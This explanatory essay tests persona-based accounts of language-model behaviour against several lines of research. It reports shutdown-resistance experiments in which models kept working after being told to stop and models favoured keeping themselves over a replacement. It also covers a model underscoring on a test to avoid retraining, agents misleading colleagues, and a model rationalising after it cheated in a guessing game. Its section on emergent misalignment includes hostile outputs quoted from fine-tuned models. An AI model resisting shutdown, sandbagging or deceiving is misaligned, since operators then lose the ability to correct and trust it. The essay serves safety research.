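Errors that no person would make seem to contradict the persona selection model, which leads us to expect a fairly human character. Marks and colleagues respond by comparing such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong. Or the author may have been unable to write the character any better, perhaps because the author also had the boiling point wrong. The line may also have a purpose unrelated to the character, such as hiding a coded message in the book's numbers.

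If an author meant a character to make an odd mistake, or could not avoid the mistake, the author is still trying to portray the character. We can therefore still predict the text from the character's traits, within the limits of the author's ability. The mistake would count against the persona model only if it were a coded message, because knowing the character would not help us predict it. Marks and colleagues think that typical odd errors are either intended or unavoidable. When a model miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", for example, they think the underlying language model probably doesn't know how many there are.

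Models sometimes make errors with numbers even when they seem to have the information to answer correctly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) compares models' stated answers about which of two numbers is larger with the answers simple classifiers could read from the models' activations. The stated answers generally got worse as the numbers grew larger or longer. The classifiers' answers were much more accurate and did not get worse. Llama also correctly answered which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger when the format was plain.

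Marks and colleagues can still call that inability, since the Assistant can know a fact and still fail to write it. But then "inability" covers ignorance, unlucky formatting, a bias toward "No", a memorised number 48 and the effect of meaningless adversarial strings. These have little in common except that each leads to a result that does not serve the Assistant's goals.

So the persona model is somewhat too easy to defend, just as the analogy of the drugged author was too easy to apply. Marks and colleagues do accept some exceptions, where they agree that the model had stopped portraying the Assistant. Models that had to repeat one word many times have produced text that resembles their training data. Claude Opus 4.5, when the user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, continued what looked like a Python program. But Marks and colleagues don't provide a rule, fixed in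 advance, for deciding which new oddities are failed portrayals and which are exceptions.

A test to distinguish inability from a hidden purpose could track how errors change as models improve. Errors due to inability should become rarer and should not consistently serve any purpose. Errors that serve a hidden purpose might persist, or serve it better. The drop in answer-switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview fits inability, although better training data could also have caused it. The goblins became more common as the models improved, so inability doesn't explain them, but they served no evident purpose either. The persona model can reasonably explain them after the fact as a trait that training gave the Assistant, but nobody could have predicted them from the Assistant's character before looking at the reward.

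### A preference in the user's words

In the cases above, forecasts based on the Assistant's goals failed because something other than goals affected the output. By contrast, in the coin toss that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed in the user's voice, the Assistant's goals affected the output, though one would expect them not to.

Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 liked with each of five that it disliked. They tested every pair twice, once with the liked task on heads and once with it on tails, which makes 50 texts. Without the switch, a bias toward the word "heads" would look like a preference between tasks. They counted only the relative probability of the two words, so the example with 88% for heads and 1% for tails scores about 99% for the preferred result. The pre-trained version usually gave the two results nearly equal probability, so the preference must have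 come from post-training.

The effect extends beyond coins. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in the text, it always changed the subject. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it wrote no poem and continued as if the request were a line in a programming notebook's file. The aversion to causing serious harm seems to carry over to text outside a conversation more reliably than the wish to be helpful.

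### Where the agency might lie

*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the persona model leaves open how much of a system's behaviour the character explains. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further, arguing that persona theory does not fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in future. Marks and colleagues describe the shoggoth, operating-system and router views, which lead to different expectations about quirks.

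If the language model is a shoggoth, some oddities should serve its own aims, and it might drop the Assistant altogether in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. On this view, the coin toss would show that the model has taken on preferences like the Assistant's. None of the quirks above looks like part of a plan, though a model with plans can also make arithmetic mistakes. Better evidence against a strong version of this view is that, outside conversations, Marks and colleagues usually see no more sign of coherent goals in the model than in a pre-trained one, as with the cat poem.

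On the operating-system view, quirks are bugs in the simulation or side effects of simple additions, such as a filter on certain content, and together they should not form a plan. The decimal error and the bias toward "No" fit this view well. The coin toss fits only if the Assistant's traits also appear in other text that the model writes.

On the router view, the mechanism that chooses between characters has a little agency. A model trained to keep users engaged, for example, might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if no character has that aim. If this view is right, we should expect abrupt changes between characters that each make sense on their own. The changes should serve something that training rewarded, and they may go wrong in unfamiliar situations because the mechanism is crude. When the shop agent suddenly began acting as if it were human, it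 looked a little like such a switch, but nobody has identified a reward that the switch would have served.

Marks and colleagues also consider that the model might be writing a whole story in which the Assistant is one character. The plot could turn in a way the Assistant neither planned nor wanted. They suggest that in the coin toss the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out the way the Assistant wants. The shop agent's recovery through an April Fool's joke is easier to understand as a plot twist than as an inference from evidence, but one episode is weak evidence.

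The coin toss can't distinguish between these views, because the Assistant's preferences and any the language model might have acquired would produce the same result. A more informative test would use a model whose Assistant prefers one task but whose training rewarded steering the conversation toward another. The coin should favour the Assistant's preferred task if the Assistant's traits leak into the user's words, and the rewarded task if there is a router. A consistent preference for a third outcome would be evidence for a shoggoth.

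## Resistance to shutdown: self-preservation or unclear instructions

An observer who takes the Assistant to be helpful and obedient would predict that it lets its operators switch it off, but in 2025 some leading models interfered with their own shutdown. No goal seems to explain quirks, whereas several goals could explain this interference, and researchers have argued about which one to attribute to the models.

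### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model learned that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

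Schlatter and colleagues then told the models in advance to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

An obvious explanation for this resistance is that the models want to survive. Theorists had expected something similar, because an agent that has been switched off can't achieve its goals, whatever they are. They call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching many others. But a model could also value survival for its own sake. If it does, clearer instructions should not reduce resistance much, because they don't make survival less attractive. A threat of permanent deletion should increase resistance,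 and whether the model has finished its task should make no difference.

### What happened when the instructions were clearer

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda checked these predictions in July 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They built a similar test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect problems until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers. The shutdown warning came with the third problem, so a model that complied would never submit anything. They also used a stricter measure than Palisade. They counted a model as compliant only if its next action was the call that triggered the shutdown, so pausing to save its work counted as a failure.

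Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they made clear that this instruction took precedence over all the others, it complied every time. They had also clarified what compliance meant, because some of the "resistance" came from runs in which the model made no call at all, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown.

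The team next told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. The clarified instructions, with and without this threat, also ended resistance in o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini over 500 runs. (No failures in 1,000 independent runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

Finally, the team returned to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is probably the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because shutdown still ended the run but no longer kept the model from finishing its task.

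The deletion threat is weaker evidence. The team added it to instructions that already gave shutdown absolute priority, which could have hidden a modest wish to survive. Such a wish would have been easier to detect if the team had added the threat to the original, less clear instructions. The message may also work as more than a threat. Thorstad treats it as telling the model the reason for the shutdown, and a good reason could make a model more willing to comply.

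### Was the model confused?

Palisade ran its own follow-up, varying the wording of the instruction and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Resistance fell but did not disappear. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than the DeepMind version. In February 2026, Palisade reported a demonstration with a robot. In simulated trials, instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

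The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggested. In *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025), Palisade Research describes the models as resisting shutdown to keep pursuing their goals. It thinks current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, which is quite different from a fear of death.

Whether the models were confused is more debatable. One reader of the DeepMind post compared the test to a maths quiz where the teacher has told pupils to let anyone who tries to take their pen have it. A pupil who hid the pen, the reader argued, could hardly claim the instructions were unclear. A member of the DeepMind team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were trivially easy and the shutdown warning was dramatic, so the model might well treat getting past the warning as the real puzzle.

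Gemini's written reasoning gives some support to the escape room explanation, in which a model takes the shutdown message to be part of the challenge. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised this possibility in 33% of runs without an advance instruction and 89% of runs with one. But confusion doesn't explain Grok 4's behavior well, because it kept resisting after Palisade had told it to comply even at the expense of the task. Thorstad points out that most of the persistent resistance came from this one model, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against a widespread problem.

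Saying that the agent wanted to finish the task and misjudged which instruction took priority is also a goal-level explanation, since it attributes a goal and a mistaken belief to the agent. So the re-examination replaced one account of what the agent wanted with another that did better on new cases, rather than with a purely mechanistic one.

Resistance could still be a concern under the second account. Another commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown so that it can finish its task is reasoning just as theorists had feared, and could do the same with almost any goal. A reply distinguished between goals that a model gets from its instructions and goals that it carries between contexts. A developer can override a goal of the first kind with a higher-ranking instruction, but a goal carried between contexts might override that instruction. Thorstad adds that an agent may have many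 goals, including respect for what people want, so we can't infer that it will resist shutdown just because survival would serve one of them.

### Tests that pull the explanations apart

Later tests cover a wider range of tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of coding agents at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings and ten positions for the request, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from the operator.

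Resistance was rare, averaging 0.8% on a set of bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while the open model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. The set-up differs too much from Palisade's for a comparison to show how much models have improved.

Without the signature, Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests on command-line tasks, compared with none when it could verify them. It also stopped for only one of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Fable 5 seems to have treated unsigned requests as possible tricks. That explanation attributes a belief to Fable 5, and it correctly predicts that Fable 5 would comply when it could verify requests.

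The same explanation works less well for other models. On the command-line tasks, suspicion was the most common reason models gave for not stopping. It appeared mostly in Qwen's replies, but models that gave this reason rarely checked the signature. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the refusals and delays came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these models said they wanted to finish their work first.

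If models resist shutdown in order to finish the task, cancelling the task should remove the motive. Resistance was lowest in all three settings when models were told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. But that message did not mention terminating the agent, so a model trying to avoid termination would have had no reason to resist either. A plain request to stop and not continue with the task is more informative, because it also did not mention termination but produced the most resistance in the developer conversations, 2.7% overall and 18.2% for Qwen. Attachment to the task might explain this resistance, since a survival drive does not.

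Attachment to the task should also grow as the task nears its end. On the bug fixes, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, but on the command-line tasks it peaked around the middle and then fell.

Many of the failures don't fit either explanation well. On the bug fixes, about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. In 77% of the failures in the runs without signatures, the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal or delay, and mostly just carried on with the task. After a long series of commands, another command may be the most likely continuation, so the model may not have taken the request into account at all. Biyani and colleagues recorded only one reply on these tasks, or two if the model checked the signature, so a model that would have stopped a step later counts as resisting. Repeating the request would help show whether the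 model had missed it or was continuing in order to finish the task.

### Resistance without an unfinished task

Other experiments remove the task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered the same question twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the proposed replacement. The researchers then counted how often it defended whichever system it was playing:

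$$\mathrm{SPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big\{\phi_i(\text{current}) = \text{keep} \ \text{ and } \ \phi_i(\text{replacement}) = \text{replace}\big\}$$

SPR is the self-preservation rate, $\phi_i$ is the model's decision in scenario $i$ when it plays the role in brackets, and $N$ is the number of scenarios (1,000). Thirteen of the 23 models had an SPR above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%.

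Nobody had interrupted a task, so a wish to finish one can't explain these results. Self-preservation explains only half of the pattern, because a model playing the replacement argued for its own installation even though it did not face shutdown. Perhaps the models just argued for whichever side they were playing.

To check, the researchers also had the models judge the same choices as outsiders. The replacement's decisions usually agreed with the outsider's, while in the most biased models the current system's did not. This gives the survival explanation some support, though a loyal advocate for the current system would behave the same way. A useful further test would be to cast the model as a human salesperson for the current system. If the bias remained, survival would probably explain little of it.

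Some of the results with real product names are hard to explain under any of these accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. A model with a survival drive should resist both, unless it treats its successor as a continuation of itself. Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with worse scores, so its low rate of resistance may reflect deference more than good judgment. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure does not reveal underlying motives.

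A related kind of apparent self-preservation also depended on the instructions. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, March 2026) describes an arithmetic test that models took after reading that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score close to 100%. Its written reasoning suggested that it had misunderstood the instructions. The prompt also said that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often took this to mean that they wanted a low score. After changes intended to make the developers' wishes clearer, the rate of these low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for o3.

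Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. That seems too strong, because the changes also made the threat of retraining less prominent by placing it in a longer document and marking it as meant for developers or as a removed section. A model disposed to avoid retraining might therefore have scored higher because it missed or discounted the threat. A cleaner test would clarify what the developers wanted and leave the threat as prominent as before.

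### Why one act supports several explanations

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* uses beliefs, desires and actions to give a general reason why researchers keep running into rival explanations. If we know two of the three, we can often work out the third. For example, suppose a dog heads for the kitchen as soon as its owner leaves the house. We know that dogs want food, so we infer that the dog believes there is food within reach.

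We can predict an animal's behavior from its goals because we have a good idea of what animals want. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Saying that a model wants to reduce its training error describes the process that shaped it, but is little help in predicting what it will do, just as saying that a dog wants to spread its genes is little help in predicting when it will go to the kitchen.

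With a language model, we usually have to infer the goal and the beliefs together from the same action. A model that resists shutdown during a maths test may want to survive and believe that the threat is real. It may want to finish the test and believe that it should do the maths first. Or it may want to please the user and believe that the warning is part of a puzzle. We can't tell which from a single run, and a formal proof discussed later, in connection with unfamiliar situations, shows that past behaviour does not determine later choices. Experiments help when they change one belief or incentive at a time, as DeepMind did when it moved the shutdown to the end of the task.

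Safety researchers increasingly accept that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues this on the grounds that confusion can produce the same act. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour* notes the criticism that alarming behaviour often has a harmless explanation. It also notes that researchers find such behaviour by searching for it, so how often it occurs in ordinary use is uncertain.

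Asking the model what it thought may not help either. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* discusses a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, had read the file containing the secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as a continuation of its own run, but never when shown the same run as an outsider. *Why did my model do that* calls this rationalisation. The commenter doubts that the model knows it cheated and is lying, and thinks the word "motives" starts to fit poorly here. Whether or not the model is lying, it would be risky to rely on its own account.

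### Do the labels explain anything?

Some critics think the problem affects the whole field. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued this in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), whose title compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach language to apes. Vansh Gupta and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026. The objection, as Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi summarise it in *Trilemma* (2026), is that researchers observe some behaviour, describe it in everyday mental terms, and then treat the description as if it established the mental state.

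The labels used in the shutdown experiments can easily suggest the wrong motive. A model could get a high "self-preservation rate" by being a loyal advocate. "Resistance" can also mislead, since it included cases where Gemini did nothing because it interpreted inaction as compliance.

Taraz and colleagues reply that attributing goals is useful for prediction. They write that an observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who does not. They do not claim that the agent has the mental states a person would have. They give no figure for the improvement, so this is more a plausible claim than a measured result.

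Their own experiment shows why this is plausible. They simulated a company in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had privately said they did not want to work with a colleague, Bob, but one of them would have to. Nobody told their agents to act on this, but 135 of 140 agents running on open models tried to get their employee the task without Bob. Once an agent has started to do this, it will probably keep objecting to the other task. The two agents usually ended in deadlock, and only 16 of 70 runs produced a valid division of the work.

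Knowing an agent's goal helped less in predicting how the agent would pursue it. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive. When the researchers gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse, a meeting that it could easily have moved, GPT-5.6 Sol used it to mislead the others in 8 of 10 runs. Kimi K3 misled the others in every run of the main experiment but rarely used the excuse. The experiment with the excuse also had stricter confidentiality rules, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior.

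Critics and defenders can use the forecasting test to settle particular cases. One could show two groups of observers the first half of many shutdown runs, give only one group a proposed goal, and compare their predictions of the second half. The test should compare "it wants to survive" with "it wants to finish", and both with a forecast that mentions no goals, such as "it will issue another command". That last forecast might well be the most accurate for the models that silently carried on.

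## Narrow training that changed a model's whole character

In the shutdown experiments, researchers changed the instructions but not the model. Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and colleagues found that fine-tuning a helpful model on insecure code can make it depart sharply from its original goals. An observer would probably have predicted that the model would write worse code but otherwise keep its goals.

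### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues collected 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code, such as a function that copies a file, and an AI replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The models wrote insecure code, but they also gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one model's answers included a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it and a recommendation of muffins laced with antifreeze for an unwanted husband. The team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026.

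The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave hostile answers 20% of the time on a few selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave hostile answers less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for code.

The flawed code was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code, to teach a security course, for instance. Most of the hostility on other subjects disappeared, even though the code was nearly identical, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

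The model had not simply lost its safety training. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley recalls that it refused to give a recipe for napalm. The team also compared it with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and those models gave hostile answers to innocent questions much less often.

Betley writes that the team did not expect the result and was lucky to find it. The experiment tested whether a model knows that it writes insecure code, and Betley happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak, so the team could easily have missed it. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts, surveyed in advance, also failed to predict that narrow harmful training would have broad effects. This secondhand account from a minor website is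 weak evidence of what experts expected.

### Asking who would write this

Marks and colleagues can correct the forecast with the persona selection model, in which training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond as the training examples do. Someone who puts a security hole in a stranger's program without mentioning it is probably not a competent and decent assistant, and may well be malicious. A malicious person would also give harmful advice about marriage and money, so we should expect hostility on those subjects too.

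Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the odds are 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than decent. A malicious assistant would plant a flaw in half of its programs, and a decent one would leave an unmentioned flaw in one program out of 50. Each flawed program then changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{decent} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{decent})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{decent})} = \frac{0.5}{0.02} \times \frac{1}{99} \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

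If the user asked for the flaw, a decent assistant would be about as likely to supply it as a malicious one. The first fraction is then close to 1, so the odds barely change, which matches the result of the control experiment.

The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the change but overestimates its size. After a handful of unrequested flaws, a perfect reasoner with these numbers would be almost sure that the Assistant was malicious. The real models changed very little after 2,000 examples and still gave mostly normal answers after 6,000, so anyone who expected the fine-tuned GPT-4o to act like a consistent villain would have been wrong most of the time.

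The same repair covers a case that has nothing to do with malice. Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* that have since gone out of use. There were 208 of these names, according to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. A person who uses such names probably did live then. (The country had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, about four decades after the 1838 edition that supplied the names, so the model seems to have picked up the century in general and not the date of the book.)

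Other results are easy to explain this way but would have been hard to predict. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on odd aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Perhaps a character with perverse tastes is also likely to have perverse morals. But if popular tastes had caused the misalignment, someone could have said that the model had become a shallow conformist, so the explanation is weak without further tests.

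### Making the bad behaviour requested

If training examples work as evidence about the Assistant's character, developers should be able to weaken that evidence without changing the answers. Tan and colleagues did this with a method they call inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples. If the instruction is "You are a malicious, evil assistant", an Assistant that writes insecure code is following instructions, so the code is weaker evidence about its character.

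The method worked on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks, and the unpopular tastes. After training, with the instruction removed, the models gave far fewer hostile answers, though they still wrote insecure code. A placebo instruction with similar wording, but no mention of errors in the code, did not help. Tan and colleagues think the right instruction makes the model assign a higher probability to the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. This explanation concerns the training mechanism and is compatible with the one about character.

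They also tested whether the effect depends on what the model believes about a character. They taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and that Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples protected against learning to answer in Spanish about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish. "You are Alice" also protected against learning to answer in capitals, but less well. An observer who knew about Bob and Alice could have predicted both effects, but not the difference in strength. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports more success in predicting strength. In a simple test, the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it kept training from instilling it.

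The protection was less complete than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined the control in which users request insecure code. After this training, GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but it gave hostile answers when the prompt included cues from the training examples, such as a statement that the task was educational.

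Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no hostile answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were hostile when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. At most 2.1% of its answers to the standard questions were hostile, but 43.3% were hostile when it had to write its answer as a Python string.

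A character might have some reason to dislike anglers, but it's hard to imagine one with a reason to dislike Python strings. Even more oddly, Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could bring the hostility back. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training examples. Once a persona has appeared, we can still predict its behavior from its traits, but to predict when it will appear, we need to know which details happened to accompany the bad examples. As with the model that might change characters for questions about the Olympics, the characters' own goals don't explain the switch.

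### Strengthening and weakening a character

If fine-tuning makes the Assistant resemble a kind of character that the model already knew about, there should be signs of that character in the model's activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for them in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Then they changed the activations $h$ in one layer by adding a multiple of a feature's direction $v$:

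$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Wang and colleagues named one feature with an especially strong effect "toxic persona" because it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o ($\alpha > 0$), the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models ($\alpha < 0$) reduced their misalignment. Several other features that affected misalignment were related to sarcasm, which fits the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that a character who gives bad medical advice may be malicious or joking.

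The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad. Misaligned answers did not appear in tests until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Training on only 120 examples of secure code then removed nearly all of the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about such quick recoveries, because a rapid return to good behaviour in its experiments was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers.

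Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did similar experiments with persona vectors, the patterns of activity that correspond to traits. Adding the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts. When bad training had given a model an unwanted trait, subtracting that trait's vector afterward reversed the change in personality but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during the training worked better, because the model could then fit the examples without acquiring as much of the trait, and it lost little or no ability.

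Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and found similar features. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and weakening them brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

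Nadaf showed that such a structure can exist before the bad training starts. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, with the speaker described first as reckless and then as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. After normal fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but it gave none when Nadaf removed these directions throughout training. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

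Two of Nadaf's results complicate the repair. Removing the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked more than a change of character. The character explanation also predicts that the control, training on requested insecure code, should lead to fewer hostile answers than training on unrequested insecure code. In this model it led to more, with hostile answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time compared with 1.8 to 5.2%.

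All this evidence comes from inside the model, but it doesn't replace a description of the model as an agent with a purely mechanical one. A researcher who knew only the direction $v$ could predict that adding it would change the output somehow. To predict that the model would start recommending crimes, the researcher would also need to know that the direction is related to villains.

### Effects without a character

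Clarke and colleagues found a pattern that is harder to explain by asking what kind of person would give such answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael got an archaic bird name. The model then gave nineteenth-century answers to Michael's other questions only 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

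The added examples contained no new evidence that the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century, and if anything they were evidence that it did not. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In a simplified version, the strength of a trait is

$$s = w_{\text{task}}\, t + w_{\text{name}}\, m,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the request is for a bird name and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 1 if the user is Michael and 0 otherwise. With only the archaic examples, training needs the two weights to add up to about 1, and it can achieve this by putting most of the total on the task. Michael's other questions have $t = 0$, so the trait hardly appears. The modern examples have $t = 1$ and $m = 0$ but lack the trait, which pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ toward 0 and therefore $w_{\text{name}}$ toward 1.

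The same pattern appeared in training data that didn't suggest any character, which counts against the explanation that the Assistant has learned to play a nineteenth-century character for Michael. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. Nobody could infer from these lists that their author speaks German. A second copy, trained on the lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a copy without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Adding clean data had the same effect on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, which has no characters to play.

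Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each test question was from the training data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more hostile answers to closer questions, and the rank correlation between distance and hostility averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Training examples written as code led to about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice.

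The correlation probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result. Their comparison with real personas is also less clear than they suggest. When they told four models to act evil, the correlation averaged close to zero, but individual values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In one of the four, Olmo, distance predicted hostility as well under the evil instruction as after fine-tuning. Their results are strong evidence against an evil persona that is equally hostile everywhere. They would fit a persona that appears more readily in familiar contexts, as would the fishing trips and Python strings.

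### Forecasts made before training

Marks and colleagues published their account after the studies of insecure code, inoculation and bird names, so it could explain those results but not predict them. Several studies bear on whether it can predict new ones.

The simplest prediction is that a trait learned on one subject will appear on others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, models that learned to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up on a single subject showed the same trait when they gave advice about health, careers and car maintenance, although the evil trait was weaker than the other two.

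Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the amount of spread is fairly regular. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often a model shows a trait on the subject it was trained on, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often it does so on another subject, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same $a$ and $b$ worked for five models from different families. When the researchers fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. An observer can therefore predict one fact about the Assistant's character from another without looking at the weights. But the line for unsafe advice changed when Mukherjee and colleagues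 trained only the last three layers. The models could still learn to give bad medical advice, but gave less bad advice on other subjects, and nothing about the character in the examples explains that difference.

Marks and colleagues also recommend putting more good AI role models into the training data. If that makes a decent Assistant more probable from the start, it should give some protection against emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such protection. Models that had read extra text about well-behaved AI acted better before the bad fine-tuning, but afterward they became misaligned like the other models. This result makes the recommendation look less useful, though it doesn't refute it, because thousands of bad examples could outweigh almost any starting assumption.

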